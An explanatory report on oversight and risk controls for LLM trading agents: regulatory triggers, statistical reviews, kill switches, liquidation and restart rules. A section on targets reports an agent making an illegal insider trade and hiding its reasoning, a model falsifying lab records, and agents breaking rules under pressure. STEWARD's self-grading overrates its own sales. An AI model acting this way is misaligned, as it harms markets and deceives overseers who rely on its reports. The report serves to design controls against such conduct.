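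The FSB also withdrew its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the replacement text, in which the FSB warns that agents do not reason like humans and that their behaviour can change when they gain new tools or prompts. Firms therefore have good reason to lower the approval threshold when an agent gains a new tool, until it has a record of using that tool.

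### Which triggers are binding, and where agents fall between the rules

FSB advice has no legal force, so a firm's duties still come from rules that predate LLM agents. ESMA's advice applies only in the EU. The table sorts the triggers by legal status.

| Trigger | EU or UK investment firm | US broker with market access |
|---|---|---|
| Block on an order's price or size | Binding | Binding |
| Block on securities the trader may not trade | Binding | Binding |
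| Shutdown after a set number of automatic executions | Binding | Industry advice (FIA) |
| Ability to cancel all open orders | Binding | Not in Rule 15c3-5 |
| Fast information for staff | Binding, within five seconds | Binding, immediate reports of completed trades |
| Warning before a hard limit | ESMA advice | Not in Rule 15c3-5 |
| Human approval for high-risk actions | FSB advice | FSB advice |
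| Yearly review of controls | Binding | Binding |

Private owners are the largest group outside these duties. A person who connects an agent to a brokerage account is neither an investment firm nor a broker, so neither RTS 6 nor Rule 15c3-5 requires that person to set any trigger. The broker must still check the orders, but its controls exist to protect the market and the broker. An agent can lose 40% of a customer's money through small trades that all pass those controls. Owners who want a drawdown limit or a monthly review usually have to set it up themselves.

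In the EU, ESMA holds that a firm giving a client direct electronic access to an exchange is solely responsible for compliance if the client is not a regulated firm. Many retail brokers process customers' orders themselves instead of providing this access, so the rule may not cover a typical retail agent.

Manipulation law raises a different problem because it depends partly on intent. If an owner tells an agent only to earn a good return, and the agent places and cancels orders in a spoofing pattern, it is unclear whose intent would count. An investigator would want to see the agent's instructions, saved messages and rejected orders, and would ask what the owner did after the first alert. An owner who let the agent keep trading after several similar alerts would find it harder to call the pattern an accident.

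## What can a monthly performance review detect?

One month's return is almost no evidence of a trading agent's skill. In the $10 million example account, the skilled agent is expected to beat cash by $83,000 a month, with a standard deviation of $289,000. If returns follow a normal distribution, the skilled agent does worse than cash in 39% of months and the unskilled agent in 50%. An owner who dismissed any agent after its first month below cash would dismiss the skilled one after 2.6 months on average.

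### How long returns take to reveal skill

Suppose the owner accepts a 5% chance of dismissing the skilled agent and wants an 80% chance of catching the unskilled one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of years of returns needed is

T = ((z₁ + z₂) ÷ (difference in Sharpe ratio))²

where z₁ = 1.645 is the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ = 0.842 is the one for 80% power. The two agents' Sharpe ratios differ by 1, so T is 2.487², or about 6.2 years. If the skilled agent's ratio were 2, about 19 months would be enough. If it were 0.5, the owner would need 25 years.

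The table applies the same 5% false-alarm rate to shorter records. The cut-offs assume that the account stays at $10 million.

| Length of record | Dismiss if the total gain above cash is below | Unskilled agents caught | Caught if the skilled agent's Sharpe ratio were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −$392,000 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 months | −$572,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 1 year | −$645,000 | 26% | 64% |
| 3 years | $151,000 | 53% | 97% |
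| 6.2 years | $2,090,000 | 80% | Over 99% |

A one-month test is barely better than dismissing 5% of agents at random. Even the yearly review that regulators require of some firms would catch only a quarter of unskilled agents if it relied on returns.

STEWARD's Sharpe ratio over 102 trading days was 1.39, without subtracting the return on cash. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the record's length in years. For STEWARD, that standard error is 1.6, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between −1.7 and 4.5. Feng and colleagues therefore don't base any claim on the system having beaten the market after adjusting for risk.

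Comparing an agent's return with the market's removes some of the noise. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the account would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* replayed three periods of roughly a year each and found that one run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. A single run would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the 91 runs was. The LLM's own randomness adds noise too. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, so an owner who switches models because another did 5 points better last year may be responding to chance.

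### Why looking every month raises false alarms

The calculation above assumes a single test at a date fixed in advance. A monthly review repeats the test as data accumulate, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten, and 32% with fifty, which is about four years of monthly reviews.

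Testing each month separately is more likely to raise at least one false alarm than retesting the full record every month. Ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of doing so because each uses new data, while ten tests on a growing record share most of their data.

The simplest correction is to require significance at about the 1% level at each of ten reviews. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5% but makes an unskilled agent harder to detect.

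### Sequential tests and the CUSUM chart

A sequential test is designed for repeated looks at the data. The version Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s compares how likely the returns would be from a skilled agent and from an unskilled one, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. In the example, the owner dismisses the agent when its returns are 16 times as likely to have come from an unskilled agent, and accepts it as skilled when they are 4.75 times as likely to have come from a skilled one. These limits keep the 5% and 20% error rates. The test takes about 3.8 years on average if the agent is unskilled and 2.7 years if it is skilled, compared with 6.2 years for the fixed test.

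Wald's test assumes that the agent's skill never changes. An owner with a good agent may worry more that it will stop being good, perhaps because other traders have copied its strategy. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for that problem. It is the same kind of running total that can detect a change in volatility. For the example account, a monthly version works like this:

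1. Start from $42,000, halfway between the unskilled agent's expected monthly gain of $0 and the skilled agent's $83,000.
2. Subtract the month's gain above cash. A loss therefore increases the result.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds $1.44 million, which is five typical monthly swings.

Suppose the agent loses $200,000, gains $100,000 and then loses $500,000. The total goes to $242,000, then $184,000, then $726,000, which is about halfway to an alarm. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains the reset in step 3. A negative total means only that recent data look normal, and discarding it lets the chart start fresh when something changes. Without the reset, the gains from two excellent years could hide a later year of decline.

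The alarm level sets the balance between false alarms and detection delay.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms, skilled agent | Average time to an alarm after the agent loses its skill |
|---|---|---|
| $870,000 | 27 months | 12 months |
| $1.44 million | 6.3 years | 23 months |
| $2.31 million | 21 years | 41 months |

The CUSUM's running total is a drawdown, measured after deducting $42,000 from each month's gain, so the CUSUM does only slightly better here than a well-chosen drawdown limit. With continuous monitoring, a 15% drawdown limit stops the unskilled agent after 2.25 years on average and the skilled one after 8.0 years. A CUSUM with the same 2.25-year delay gives a false alarm on the skilled agent every 8.6 years. The CUSUM's practical advantage is that the owner can measure gains against an index instead of cash, and so catch an agent that makes money but lags the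 market, which a drawdown limit on the account would miss.

### What happened when investors tried this on fund managers

Philips, Yashchin and Stein adapted the CUSUM to fund managers in 2003. They measured skill by the information ratio, the yearly return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that difference. The documentation of *cusumActMgr*, which implements their method, describes a ratio of 0.5 sustained for five years or more as exceptional. If a manager's ratio falls from 0.5 to 0, the method takes 41 months on average to detect the change. In a conventional test, a manager with a ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual standard for significance.

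The comparison makes the CUSUM look better than it is, because some of its speed comes from allowing false alarms. It raises one about every seven years for a manager who is still good, so an investor with 20 good managers would get about three a year.

Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested a CUSUM on real funds, using data from 1993 to 2020. It chose managers with above-median records and waited for an alarm. The alarm counted as right if the manager's performance did not improve over the next three years. This happened in 52.8% of cases, which is little better than a coin toss.

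The firm then checked three things about each manager who had set off an alarm: whether the manager had beaten funds with a similar style, whether those funds had beaten the market over the long run, and whether they had lagged the wider market while the manager was struggling, which would suggest that the style was out of fashion. Managers who passed all three checks recovered 62.1% of the time, and the full procedure was right in 59.5% of cases. These figures come from the firm's own test of its method. The firm treats an alarm as a reason for closer analysis, which is also the sensible response for a trading agent.

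An agent's owner can easily create similar traders for comparison. A paper account could run the same strategy with a different random seed, or with random shares from the same sectors. If the copies also lose money, the strategy or the market is a more likely cause than a fault in one agent.

### What a single month can show

Some parts of an agent's work produce much clearer evidence than its returns.

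| What to check | Source of the data | What one month can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adherence | Trade log, compared with the limits | A single breach is enough |
| Costs | Bills from the broker and the LLM provider | The exact amount |
| Unfilled orders | Broker's order records | The rate to within about 10 points, from 100 orders |
| Forecast accuracy | Forecasts saved before the outcome | Only very poor or very good forecasting |
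| Drift from the mandate | Daily holdings | The exact share invested, by sector and in total |
| Use of limits | Log of rejected orders | Whether the agent keeps running into the same limit |

A reviewer can count rule breaches in the trade log without statistics, but the log also allows less obvious checks. Naja and colleagues describe nine tests that an outsider can run on a trade log. Five examine whether losses stayed within the stops, whether the agent's settings drifted, whether it took more risk after losses, and whether it kept to its position limit. The other four separate the agent's conduct from the performance of the assets it traded.

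Profitability is hard to judge even when an agent trades often. Hygentra's busiest agent made 1,507 trades over more than six months, and its win rate was about 2.2 percentage points below break-even. If the trades were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points, so the shortfall is only about 1.7 standard errors. Crypto prices tend to move together, which makes the evidence weaker still.

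STEWARD's LLM calls cost about $4.40 a trading day, or $1,100 a year. That is 1.1% of its $100,000 account, a noticeable part of any likely advantage over the market. The same cost would be trivial for a $10 million account.

The review could also have caught STEWARD's low exposure early. The account moved only 0.16% for each 1% move in the S&P 500 fund, compared with 0.64% in the simulation of the Portfolio Manager's targets, partly because so many orders went unfilled. An owner would have seen from one month of order records that the agent was not mostly following its plan.

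Drift can also appear suddenly. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* describes a replay of 2020 in which agents held, on average, 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they still had only 42% in shares. Proving from returns that this was poor judgment would take years, but if the mandate had required at least 50% in shares, a review at the end of March would have shown the breach.

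A review can also score individual trades. The same benchmark compared each purchase or sale with the same trade made that day in a random share from the same sector, which removes most of the market's influence. Across 9,101 decisions, the average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The shares the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days, which suggests the agents sold too early.

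This method uses the data better, but a month is still a short record. Suppose a share's five-day return typically differs from its sector's by 4 percentage points. The average over a hundred independent trades would have a standard error of 0.4 points, so the review could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 1 point per trade. Few traders could sustain an advantage close to that size.

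### How STEWARD grades its own work

STEWARD reviews itself every evening. Code first collects the last two days' sales, the last five days' purchases with their returns, and the system's last ten next-day forecasts, scored against what happened. It also lists shares that moved 8% or more in five days but that the system did not hold. An LLM called the Evening Analyst then grades each trade as correct, premature or wrong, and chooses one of nine causes for each wrong purchase, such as chasing a price that had already risen. Finally, it forecasts the next day.

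The next morning, the Portfolio Manager receives a summary calculated by code. It includes the win rate and average return for small, medium and large purchases, so the agent can check whether its most confident trades do better.

The Evening Analyst made 38 predictions that the market would rise or fall the next day, and 37% were right. The market rose on 54% of days, so always predicting a rise would have been right much more often. If each forecast had a 54% chance of being right, a result this bad would still occur about 3% of the time. That is good evidence that the forecasts were not useful, but it doesn't establish that doing the opposite would make money. It would take about 420 forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from the 54% base rate.

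The Evening Analyst graded sales much more favorably, marking 134 of 163 (82%) as correct. Feng and colleagues also used code to compare each sold share with the market over the next 20 trading days. By that measure, only 42% of the sales that the agents chose to make were correct. The second percentage counts lots matched to earlier purchases instead of whole sales, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

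These sales gave up $19,900 of later gains, a large sum for an account that started with $100,000. That figure overstates the agents' mistakes, because the market was rising and the sales freed money for other uses. Over 20 days, the shares they sold beat the market by only 0.44 points on average. The Evening Analyst also grades sales within two days, when a sale can look reasonable given what the agents knew. Even so, an owner who read only the grades would have had no reason to examine the sales.

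### Why code should do the scoring

Feng and colleagues list self-grading as one of the main ways a self-improving system can fail, because agents tend to assess themselves optimistically. If the system then changes its instructions in response to those grades, it may preserve its worst habits. Code, by contrast, applies the same formula to every trade, and anyone can rerun it on the same records. It also showed the Evening Analyst the 37% hit rate each evening, regardless of how the analyst rated its own forecasts.

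Even when code does the scoring, someone has to choose the benchmark and the number of days, and the choice can reverse the result, as it did when Feng and colleagues compared STEWARD's stop orders with its agents' sales. The owner should fix both before the review starts, as with any other trigger, or it becomes easy to pick whichever measure favors the agent.

An LLM is still useful for questions that no formula can answer, such as why a purchase went wrong. It shouldn't have write access to the data used to calculate the scores. STEWARD's evaluation uses the broker's record of trades, which the agents cannot edit.

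### When the review becomes a target

A review can change the behavior it measures. STEWARD's account was more invested after periods when its forecasts had done well (a correlation of 0.34), which would make sense if the agents responded to their grades. The evidence is weak, though. Feng and colleagues tested six such relationships, and this one falls just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.08). The market's direction could also have affected both the forecasts' success and the amount invested.

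A badly chosen target can reward an agent for taking risk. Suppose the owner keeps an agent only if it beats cash by 2% in a month. The skilled agent succeeds 34% of the time and the unskilled agent 24%. If the unskilled agent triples its volatility to 30% a year, it succeeds 41% of the time, more often than the skilled agent, although its expected return is still zero. Even if no agent plans this, an owner who runs many versions of an agent and keeps those that pass will tend to keep the riskiest ones.

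The agent may also break rules to meet the target. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran GPT-4 as a trading agent under pressure from a manager to perform. It made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning when it reported back. That model is now old, and the experiment alone can't show how common such behavior is.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested the problem more broadly in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. The benchmark, later revised to cover newer models, has 40 scenarios, four of them in finance. In each, an agent works with files and commands in an isolated computer environment, and its instructions include both a performance target and ethical, legal or safety rules. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day, but only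 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes "data quality corrections".

Each scenario has a "mandated" version, which orders the agent to reach the target, and an "incentivized" version, which only describes what depends on reaching it. Four LLMs scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve models had rates of at least 25%. Zero violations in 80 runs is compatible with failure in up to about 9% of scenarios.

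Agents broke the rules only slightly less often when the wording was softer. Among the 473 pairs in which both versions ran, they broke the rules in 34% of the mandated versions and 29% of the incentivized ones. Newer models were not reliably better. The rate rose in four of nine model families and fell in five, and for GPT it rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. An owner who upgrades an agent's model should therefore repeat any tests of how it follows rules.

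When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards, the share of violations it identified as unethical ranged from 61% to 96% across models. A separate review by the same model can therefore catch some misconduct, but a model that is good at spotting falsified records may still judge its own trades too generously.

The scenarios are synthetic and no person checked the judges' scores, although at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation in 96.5% of cases. A bigger limitation is that both versions contain a target, so the benchmark shows that agents break rules when they have targets but not how much the targets contribute.

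*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) later made that kind of comparison for pressure to finish the job. It gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for a second signature on a payment. Each model did the same tasks with and without this pressure, which consisted of instructions to keep going until the work was done and up to six automatic reminders. Code checked whether the agent had broken the rule.

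| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance was rarely the reason. Violation rates for these rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Where the rule appeared mattered more than pressure, which suggests that an owner should put a trading agent's limits directly in its instructions as well as enforce them in code.

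None of the tasks involved trading, and an instruction to finish a job differs from a return target. But an agent told to end the month 2% ahead faces a similar choice when it is 1% behind on the last day. It is safer to keep return targets in the owner's scoring code rather than in the agent's instructions, and to tell the agent that ending a month behind is acceptable. Neither benchmark tested that instruction, so an owner should try it in a paper account first.

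## When a trigger fires, should the agent pause, reduce its positions or sell everything?

The right response depends on what caused the trigger to fire, but the system has to respond before anyone knows the cause. A mild response costs little if the alarm is false but leaves the account exposed if it is real, while selling everything removes the exposure but makes a false alarm expensive. The table lists seven responses from mildest to strongest.

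| Response | What it stops | What continues | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Nothing | Everything | Nobody reads the message in time |
| Demote | Chosen actions, until a person approves them | All other actions | Approval comes too late |
| Pause | New positions | Existing positions | A hedge stays half built |
| Cancel open orders | Orders waiting in the market | Positions, and new orders unless code blocks them | The stop orders that protect holdings disappear |
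| Reduce | Part of the account's exposure | The remaining positions | Sales at poor prices |
| Liquidate | All exposure to prices | The agent, unless code pauses it too | A missed rebound, or an agent that buys everything back |
| Disconnect | All messages to the broker | Positions, and usually orders already placed | Nobody can sell through the system |

### Notifying, demoting and pausing

A notification suits a noisy signal, because a false alarm takes only a minute of somebody's attention. But if the alarm is real, the account can keep losing money until that person acts, and in a volatile market the losses can grow significantly during a half-hour meeting.

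How well demotion works also depends on how quickly people respond. The six strategy changes that needed approval in AllPath waited between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, the longest over a weekend. An order may no longer make sense after a long wait, so AllPath's approval screen shows the price at which the rule fired beside the current one. In Zhang's demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 fired at $154.62, but the approver saw a current price of $164.15. Demotion should normally cover only purchases, because a sale meant to limit losses can become useless while it waits for approval.

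Pausing an agent can leave it with a risky position. Suppose the agent buys $1 million of a chip company's shares and plans to hedge by selling short $1 million of a chip fund, a trade that gains when the fund falls. If the shares typically move 2.5% a day, the fund 2%, and their correlation is 0.8, the complete trade has a typical daily swing of $15,000. If the agent is paused between the two orders, the swing is $25,000. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), who propose a control system for AI agents called *MI9*, warn that abruptly terminating a trading agent can leave positions unhedged.

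A strict pause would block the short sale in a hedge because it opens a new position. FIA notes that a kill switch may instead allow orders that reduce risk and block those that increase it. The agent could also submit both orders of a hedge as one plan, and code could let it finish any hedge recorded before the pause.

Pausing a strategy can also turn off its stop-loss rules by accident. This happens in AllPath when the pause changes the strategy's status, because the monitor checks only strategies with an active status. A pause should block new purchases but leave the loss checks running.

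### Cancelling orders and disconnecting

Cancelling every open order also cancels stop orders, such as those STEWARD keeps with the broker. STEWARD's breaker cancels only pending purchases, which is safer unless the stops are faulty.

Disconnecting the agent is useful when nobody trusts the software, but the broker may still fill orders it already holds. Some exchanges offer to cancel a trader's orders when the connection drops. FIA wants this to be optional because cancelling orders can add risk, for example by removing a hedge. It also notes that brokers who route customers' orders through their own systems typically can't pass such cancellations on, so the customer has to contact the broker. An owner therefore needs a way to reach the account that doesn't depend on the agent's computer, such as the broker's website or phone line.

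UK law treats stopping an algorithm and managing its positions as separate tasks. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the UK version of RTS 6, requires a firm's continuity plan to cover both shutting down the algorithm and managing outstanding orders and positions by other means.

### Pausing against liquidating

The case for selling everything is that a paused account keeps all its exposure. At five times normal volatility, the example account's typical daily move is $315,000, and on one day in a hundred it would lose more than $730,000. An owner who doesn't know why the account is losing money has little reason to keep taking that risk.

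The case for pausing is that nobody can undo a sale. Unless losses tend to continue, holding cash also gives up the agent's expected return. Selling may fetch a poor price too. A common rule of thumb estimates how far an order moves the price against the seller:

cost as a share of the order = daily volatility × √(order value ÷ value of that share traded per day)

The example account has 20 holdings of $500,000, each moving 1.2% on a normal day. The table gives the estimated cost of selling all of them.

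| Daily trading in each share | Cost at normal volatility | Cost at five times normal volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (a large company) | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| $5 million (a small company) | $38,000 | $190,000 |

So for a $10 million account in large US shares, price impact is a weak reason not to sell everything. It matters much more for thinly traded shares, for bigger accounts and on days when many firms sell at once, a case the rule of thumb doesn't cover.

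Reducing positions is often a good compromise in thin markets. Under the same rule, selling half of each holding costs about 35% as much as selling everything, because each order is smaller and moves the price less. In the table's worst case, the account would halve its risk for $67,000. The agent should sell the same fraction of each holding, because selling the easiest ones first leaves the account concentrated in those that are hardest to sell.

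The backtest of STEWARD's rules gives some evidence for liquidating, but the evidence is inconsistent. With momentum purchases, the breaker nearly halved the worst drawdown. Feng and colleagues also report the largest fall in each of four crises.

| Crisis | All rules except the breaker | All rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23% | 18% |
| 2020 | 25% | 30% |
| 2022 | 19% | 18% |
| 2026 (chip shares) | 39% | 27% |

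The breaker helped in 2018 and 2026, made little difference in 2022 and made results worse in 2020. The simulated breaker stayed out of the market overnight, and the US market opened higher after several of its worst days in March 2020, so the rule probably missed some rebounds. None of these four falls is close to the 60% maximum drawdown without the breaker, so much of its benefit must have come at other times. The simulation also uses the same trading cost in a crash as in a calm market, which favors a rule that sells everything.

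### Matching the response to the cause

Two comparisons can usually narrow down the cause within minutes: the account's loss against the market's, and the agent's plans against the broker's record of orders and holdings. For example, if an account that normally moves 0.6% for each 1% move in the index loses 3% on a day when the index falls 5%, the market explains the loss.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
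|---|---|---|
| Market shock, sound agent | The loss fits the market's fall, and the orders fit the plans | Pause purchases; reduce holdings if the account is now riskier than its owner wants |
| Faulty agent, calm market | Repeated or unplanned orders | Kill switch; a person then reverses the trades the fault caused |
| Market shock and faulty agent | A large market fall and unplanned orders | Kill switch; code or a person then reduces holdings |
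| Bad data | Price sources disagree | Block automatic orders; sell nothing until the sources agree |

When the agent is working properly, the main question is how much risk to keep, and the agent can help by choosing which holdings to sell.

When there is a fault, the orders need to be stopped quickly. In 2012, faulty software caused Knight Capital, a US broker, to build up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes. But in a calm market, selling is less urgent, and holdings that the agent chose before the fault began don't need to be sold.

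When a trigger both pauses the agent and sells its positions, the order matters. If code sells the positions without first pausing the agent, an agent that aims to be 90% invested will hold a lot of cash and may start buying again.

Bad data makes automatic liquidation dangerous. If a feed reports one of the example account's holdings at a tenth of its true price, the account appears to have lost $450,000. That exceeds a 3% limit, so the code would sell 20 healthy holdings. Bad data can also keep a trigger from firing. AllPath once received an invalid value for a previous closing price. In most programming languages, any "less than" comparison with such a value is false, so a loss check would not fire. AllPath's code rejected the value.

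When a loss trigger fires, code should block purchases immediately, because a mistaken block does little harm, but it should confirm the loss with a second price source before selling.

### The breakers in AllPath and STEWARD

| | AllPath | STEWARD |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Drawdown from the account's peak, at a level the operator sets | 3% loss in a day |
| Response | The agent's nightly strategy changes need approval | Code cancels pending purchases and sells everything |
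| What continues | Trading under existing rules, including stop-losses | Research and reviews, but no purchases that day |
| Re-arming | A person resets it | The count starts again the next day |
| Times fired | 0 | 0 |

The responses differ partly because the builders worried about different dangers. AllPath's breaker protects against an agent that rewrites its strategy badly, and it can hand decisions back to an operator. It leaves current holdings unchanged, so in a crash the account depends on each strategy's stop-loss rules. STEWARD runs with no person in the trading loop, so its breaker has to act by itself. FIA treats a kill switch as a last resort that a person decides to use.

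STEWARD's breaker also breaks the rule that the rest of its failure handling follows, that a failure should remove an action instead of adding one. If the Portfolio Manager's call fails, for instance, the session ends without orders. Liquidation adds a batch of orders when prices may be at their least reliable. Feng and colleagues describe no human review before the agent buys again. An agent that lost 3% on each of three consecutive days would be down 8.7% and could still be trading on the fourth morning.

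AllPath's order checks sensibly never block an order to close an option position because of its value, since Zhang regards a control that traps someone in a position as a hazard in itself. A limit on trades per day still applies to these orders, though, and a similar limit could cause problems for the example account. If the agent had already traded that morning, the account's limit of 20 orders a day would prevent it from selling 20 holdings, so sales that reduce positions should not count towards the limit.

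Even permitted sales can stall halfway. During an outage in AllPath, the system sold a strategy's shares but took two and a half hours to close the related options, with 18 logged errors before the orders went through. A closing procedure needs an alarm for positions that are still open after, say, ten minutes.

Neither breaker fired, so the deployments don't show whether the sales would have filled and at what prices, or whether the reset would have worked. They also don't establish a low false-alarm rate, because zero firings in 102 trading days is compatible with a rate of up to about seven a year.

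A drill can test some of this. If someone lowered STEWARD's limit from 3% to 0.3% in the paper account, the breaker would probably fire within a week, because the account seems to have ended about three days in ten down by at least that much. That estimate assumes its returns were roughly normally distributed. The drill would test the cancellations, sales, messages and reset. It wouldn't test what prices the sales would get in a crash, because simulated orders don't move the market.

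### The four levels in MI9

MI9, developed at the bank Barclays, has four increasingly strict levels of containment for agents in general. At the first, the agent works normally under closer monitoring, and humans approve high-risk decisions. At the second, it can finish its current task but can't make new plans. At the third, it loses access to some tools or can only read from them. At the fourth, the system moves it into a simulated environment, where its orders receive realistic replies but have no effect.

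Letting the agent finish its current task would avoid leaving a hedge half-built, but is the wrong response if that task is faulty. Isolating the agent so that its trades are only simulated helps with diagnosis, because reviewers can safely watch it repeat its mistake. Before a restart, someone must remove the simulated trades from the agent's memory, or it will count shares it never bought among its holdings.

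In an investment banking example, Wang and colleagues increase monitoring when a trading agent strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. They restrict the agent if it tries to trade an unauthorized product and isolate it if a position exceeds 150% of its limit. But isolating the agent leaves the oversized position in the account with nobody managing it. A hard limit on position size would have blocked the order that created it.

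The evaluation used 1,033 scenarios from several industries. LLMs wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. By this scoring, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts before they finished, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. The scenarios don't include a live market, so they can't show how any level of containment would affect a portfolio.

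### An emergency on the example account

The states below combine these responses for the example account. Code checks the account every minute. The thresholds are illustrative and would need adjusting for an account with different volatility.

| State | Starts when | What the agent may do | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | | Trade within its hard limits | |
| Restricted | The day's loss reaches $150,000 | Sell; buy with approval | The loss stays below $100,000 for 30 minutes |
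| Paused | The loss reaches $200,000, the agent repeats an order three times in ten minutes, or its records don't match the broker's | Propose sales for approval | The risk manager records the cause and approves a restart |
| Closing | The loss reaches $300,000 and a second price source agrees | Nothing; code sells half of each holding, and the rest at a loss of $500,000 | The sales finish |
| Under review | Closing ends | Research, with no orders | The risk manager and a second person approve a restart |

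Under the fat-tailed distribution used to set shock thresholds, a sound agent would end the day beyond the first loss threshold about three times a year, the second once or twice a year, and the third about once every two years. Losses that cross a threshold during the day but recover before the close would add to those figures.

The restricted state starts and ends at different loss thresholds so that the agent doesn't repeatedly switch in and out of it. With a single $150,000 threshold, an account whose loss was exactly at that level would change state about eight times in the next three hours. With the lower exit threshold, the account has to recover $50,000, about three times its typical half-hourly move, before the restriction ends.

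Now suppose the market falls sharply on a day when the agent also has a fault that makes it repeat orders.

| Time | Day's loss | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $30,000 | Prices are falling; the agent trades as usual | Normal |
| 10:38 | $154,000 | Code starts sending purchases to the risk manager for approval | Restricted |
| 10:41 | $161,000 | The agent requests the same $400,000 purchase three times; code pauses it and cancels pending purchases, but keeps the stop orders | Paused |
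| 10:55 | $190,000 | The risk manager finds that an identical order filled twice at 10:31, and sells the extra shares | Paused |
| 11:26 | $303,000 | A second price source confirms the loss; code starts selling half of each holding | Closing |
| 11:49 | $322,000 | Sales of 17 holdings are complete; code lowers the asking price for the other three | Closing |
| 12:04 | $331,000 | Code finishes selling and resizes the stop orders to match the remaining shares | Under review |
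| 16:00 | $428,000 | The market closes after falling another 2% | Under review |

Selling half the account saved about $100,000 that afternoon. If prices had risen 2%, the sale would have cost about as much. The pause at 10:41 was an easier decision because it stopped a known fault and cost almost nothing. Resizing the stop orders after a partial sale is easy to forget, but an order that still covers the original number of shares could later sell shares the account no longer owns.

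### Who may restart the agent, and on what evidence

In this design, code can on its own move the agent to a stricter state, but only a person can end a pause or a review. Similarly, under the *Algorithm approval process* of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), firms should have manual and automatic kill switches that need manual intervention before trading restarts. The PRA (2018) also expects firms to make someone responsible for these controls. FIA adds that a trader shouldn't be able to override a kill switch that the broker has used.

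A private owner is often the agent's builder and risk manager too. AllPath requires its operator to confirm twice before activating or pausing a strategy, and it warns about re-arming rules that have already fired. A waiting period would also help. If the owner can't restart the agent before the next trading day and must first write down why it stopped, they are less likely to restart it just to win back the morning's loss.

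The evidence required for a restart should depend on what caused the stop. After a market shock, the owner could require volatility to return to less than twice its usual level. If the owner measures volatility over 20 trading days, one day with a move ten times the usual size would keep it at about 2.4 times its usual level for 20 days, even if the market became calm the next morning. A five-day measure would meet the requirement after five days. If the account were fully in cash, the extra 15 days could cost the skilled agent about $60,000 in expected gains.

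After a fault, the builder should reproduce the failure and then show that the corrected agent handles the same inputs properly. This requires saved inputs, which STEWARD keeps for most of its LLM calls. After a data error, the feed should agree with a second source for at least a full trading day.

Whatever the cause, someone should check that the agent's record of its holdings matches the broker's. In the example, code sold half of each holding while the agent had no access to orders. If the agent restarted with its old records, it might try to sell shares it no longer held, or buy them all back because its last plan still included them.

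The agent should also return in the restricted state, with half its usual position limits, for perhaps 20 trading days. That is too short to judge its skill from returns, but long enough to see whether it repeats orders again. The daily loss count resets to zero each morning, but the account's 10% drawdown limit should carry over across restarts unless the risk manager deliberately resets it from a new starting value.

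## Can an agent revise its own strategy without weakening its limits?

An agent can revise its own strategy without weakening its limits if it cannot change those limits. STEWARD and AllPath both keep their account-wide limits in code or settings that the agent cannot edit. Limits written into the strategy itself are less secure. For example, AllPath's agent could change the price at which it would sell a falling share, and it sometimes moved that price further from the market price.

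### From a trigger to a revision

A trigger should start a diagnosis, and a revision should follow only if the diagnosis finds a fault in the strategy. If bad data or a market-wide fall caused a 10% loss, rewriting the strategy doesn't address the cause. If the strategy is at fault, the agent or a person drafts a change, code checks its form, someone tests it on past inputs, and a person or program decides whether it takes effect. Neither AllPath nor STEWARD starts a revision in response to a loss. Their revisions come from scheduled reviews, nightly in AllPath and quarterly in STEWARD, or from AllPath's operator chatting with the agent. If AllPath's drawdown breaker fires, however, the agent's nightly revisions must wait for approval again.

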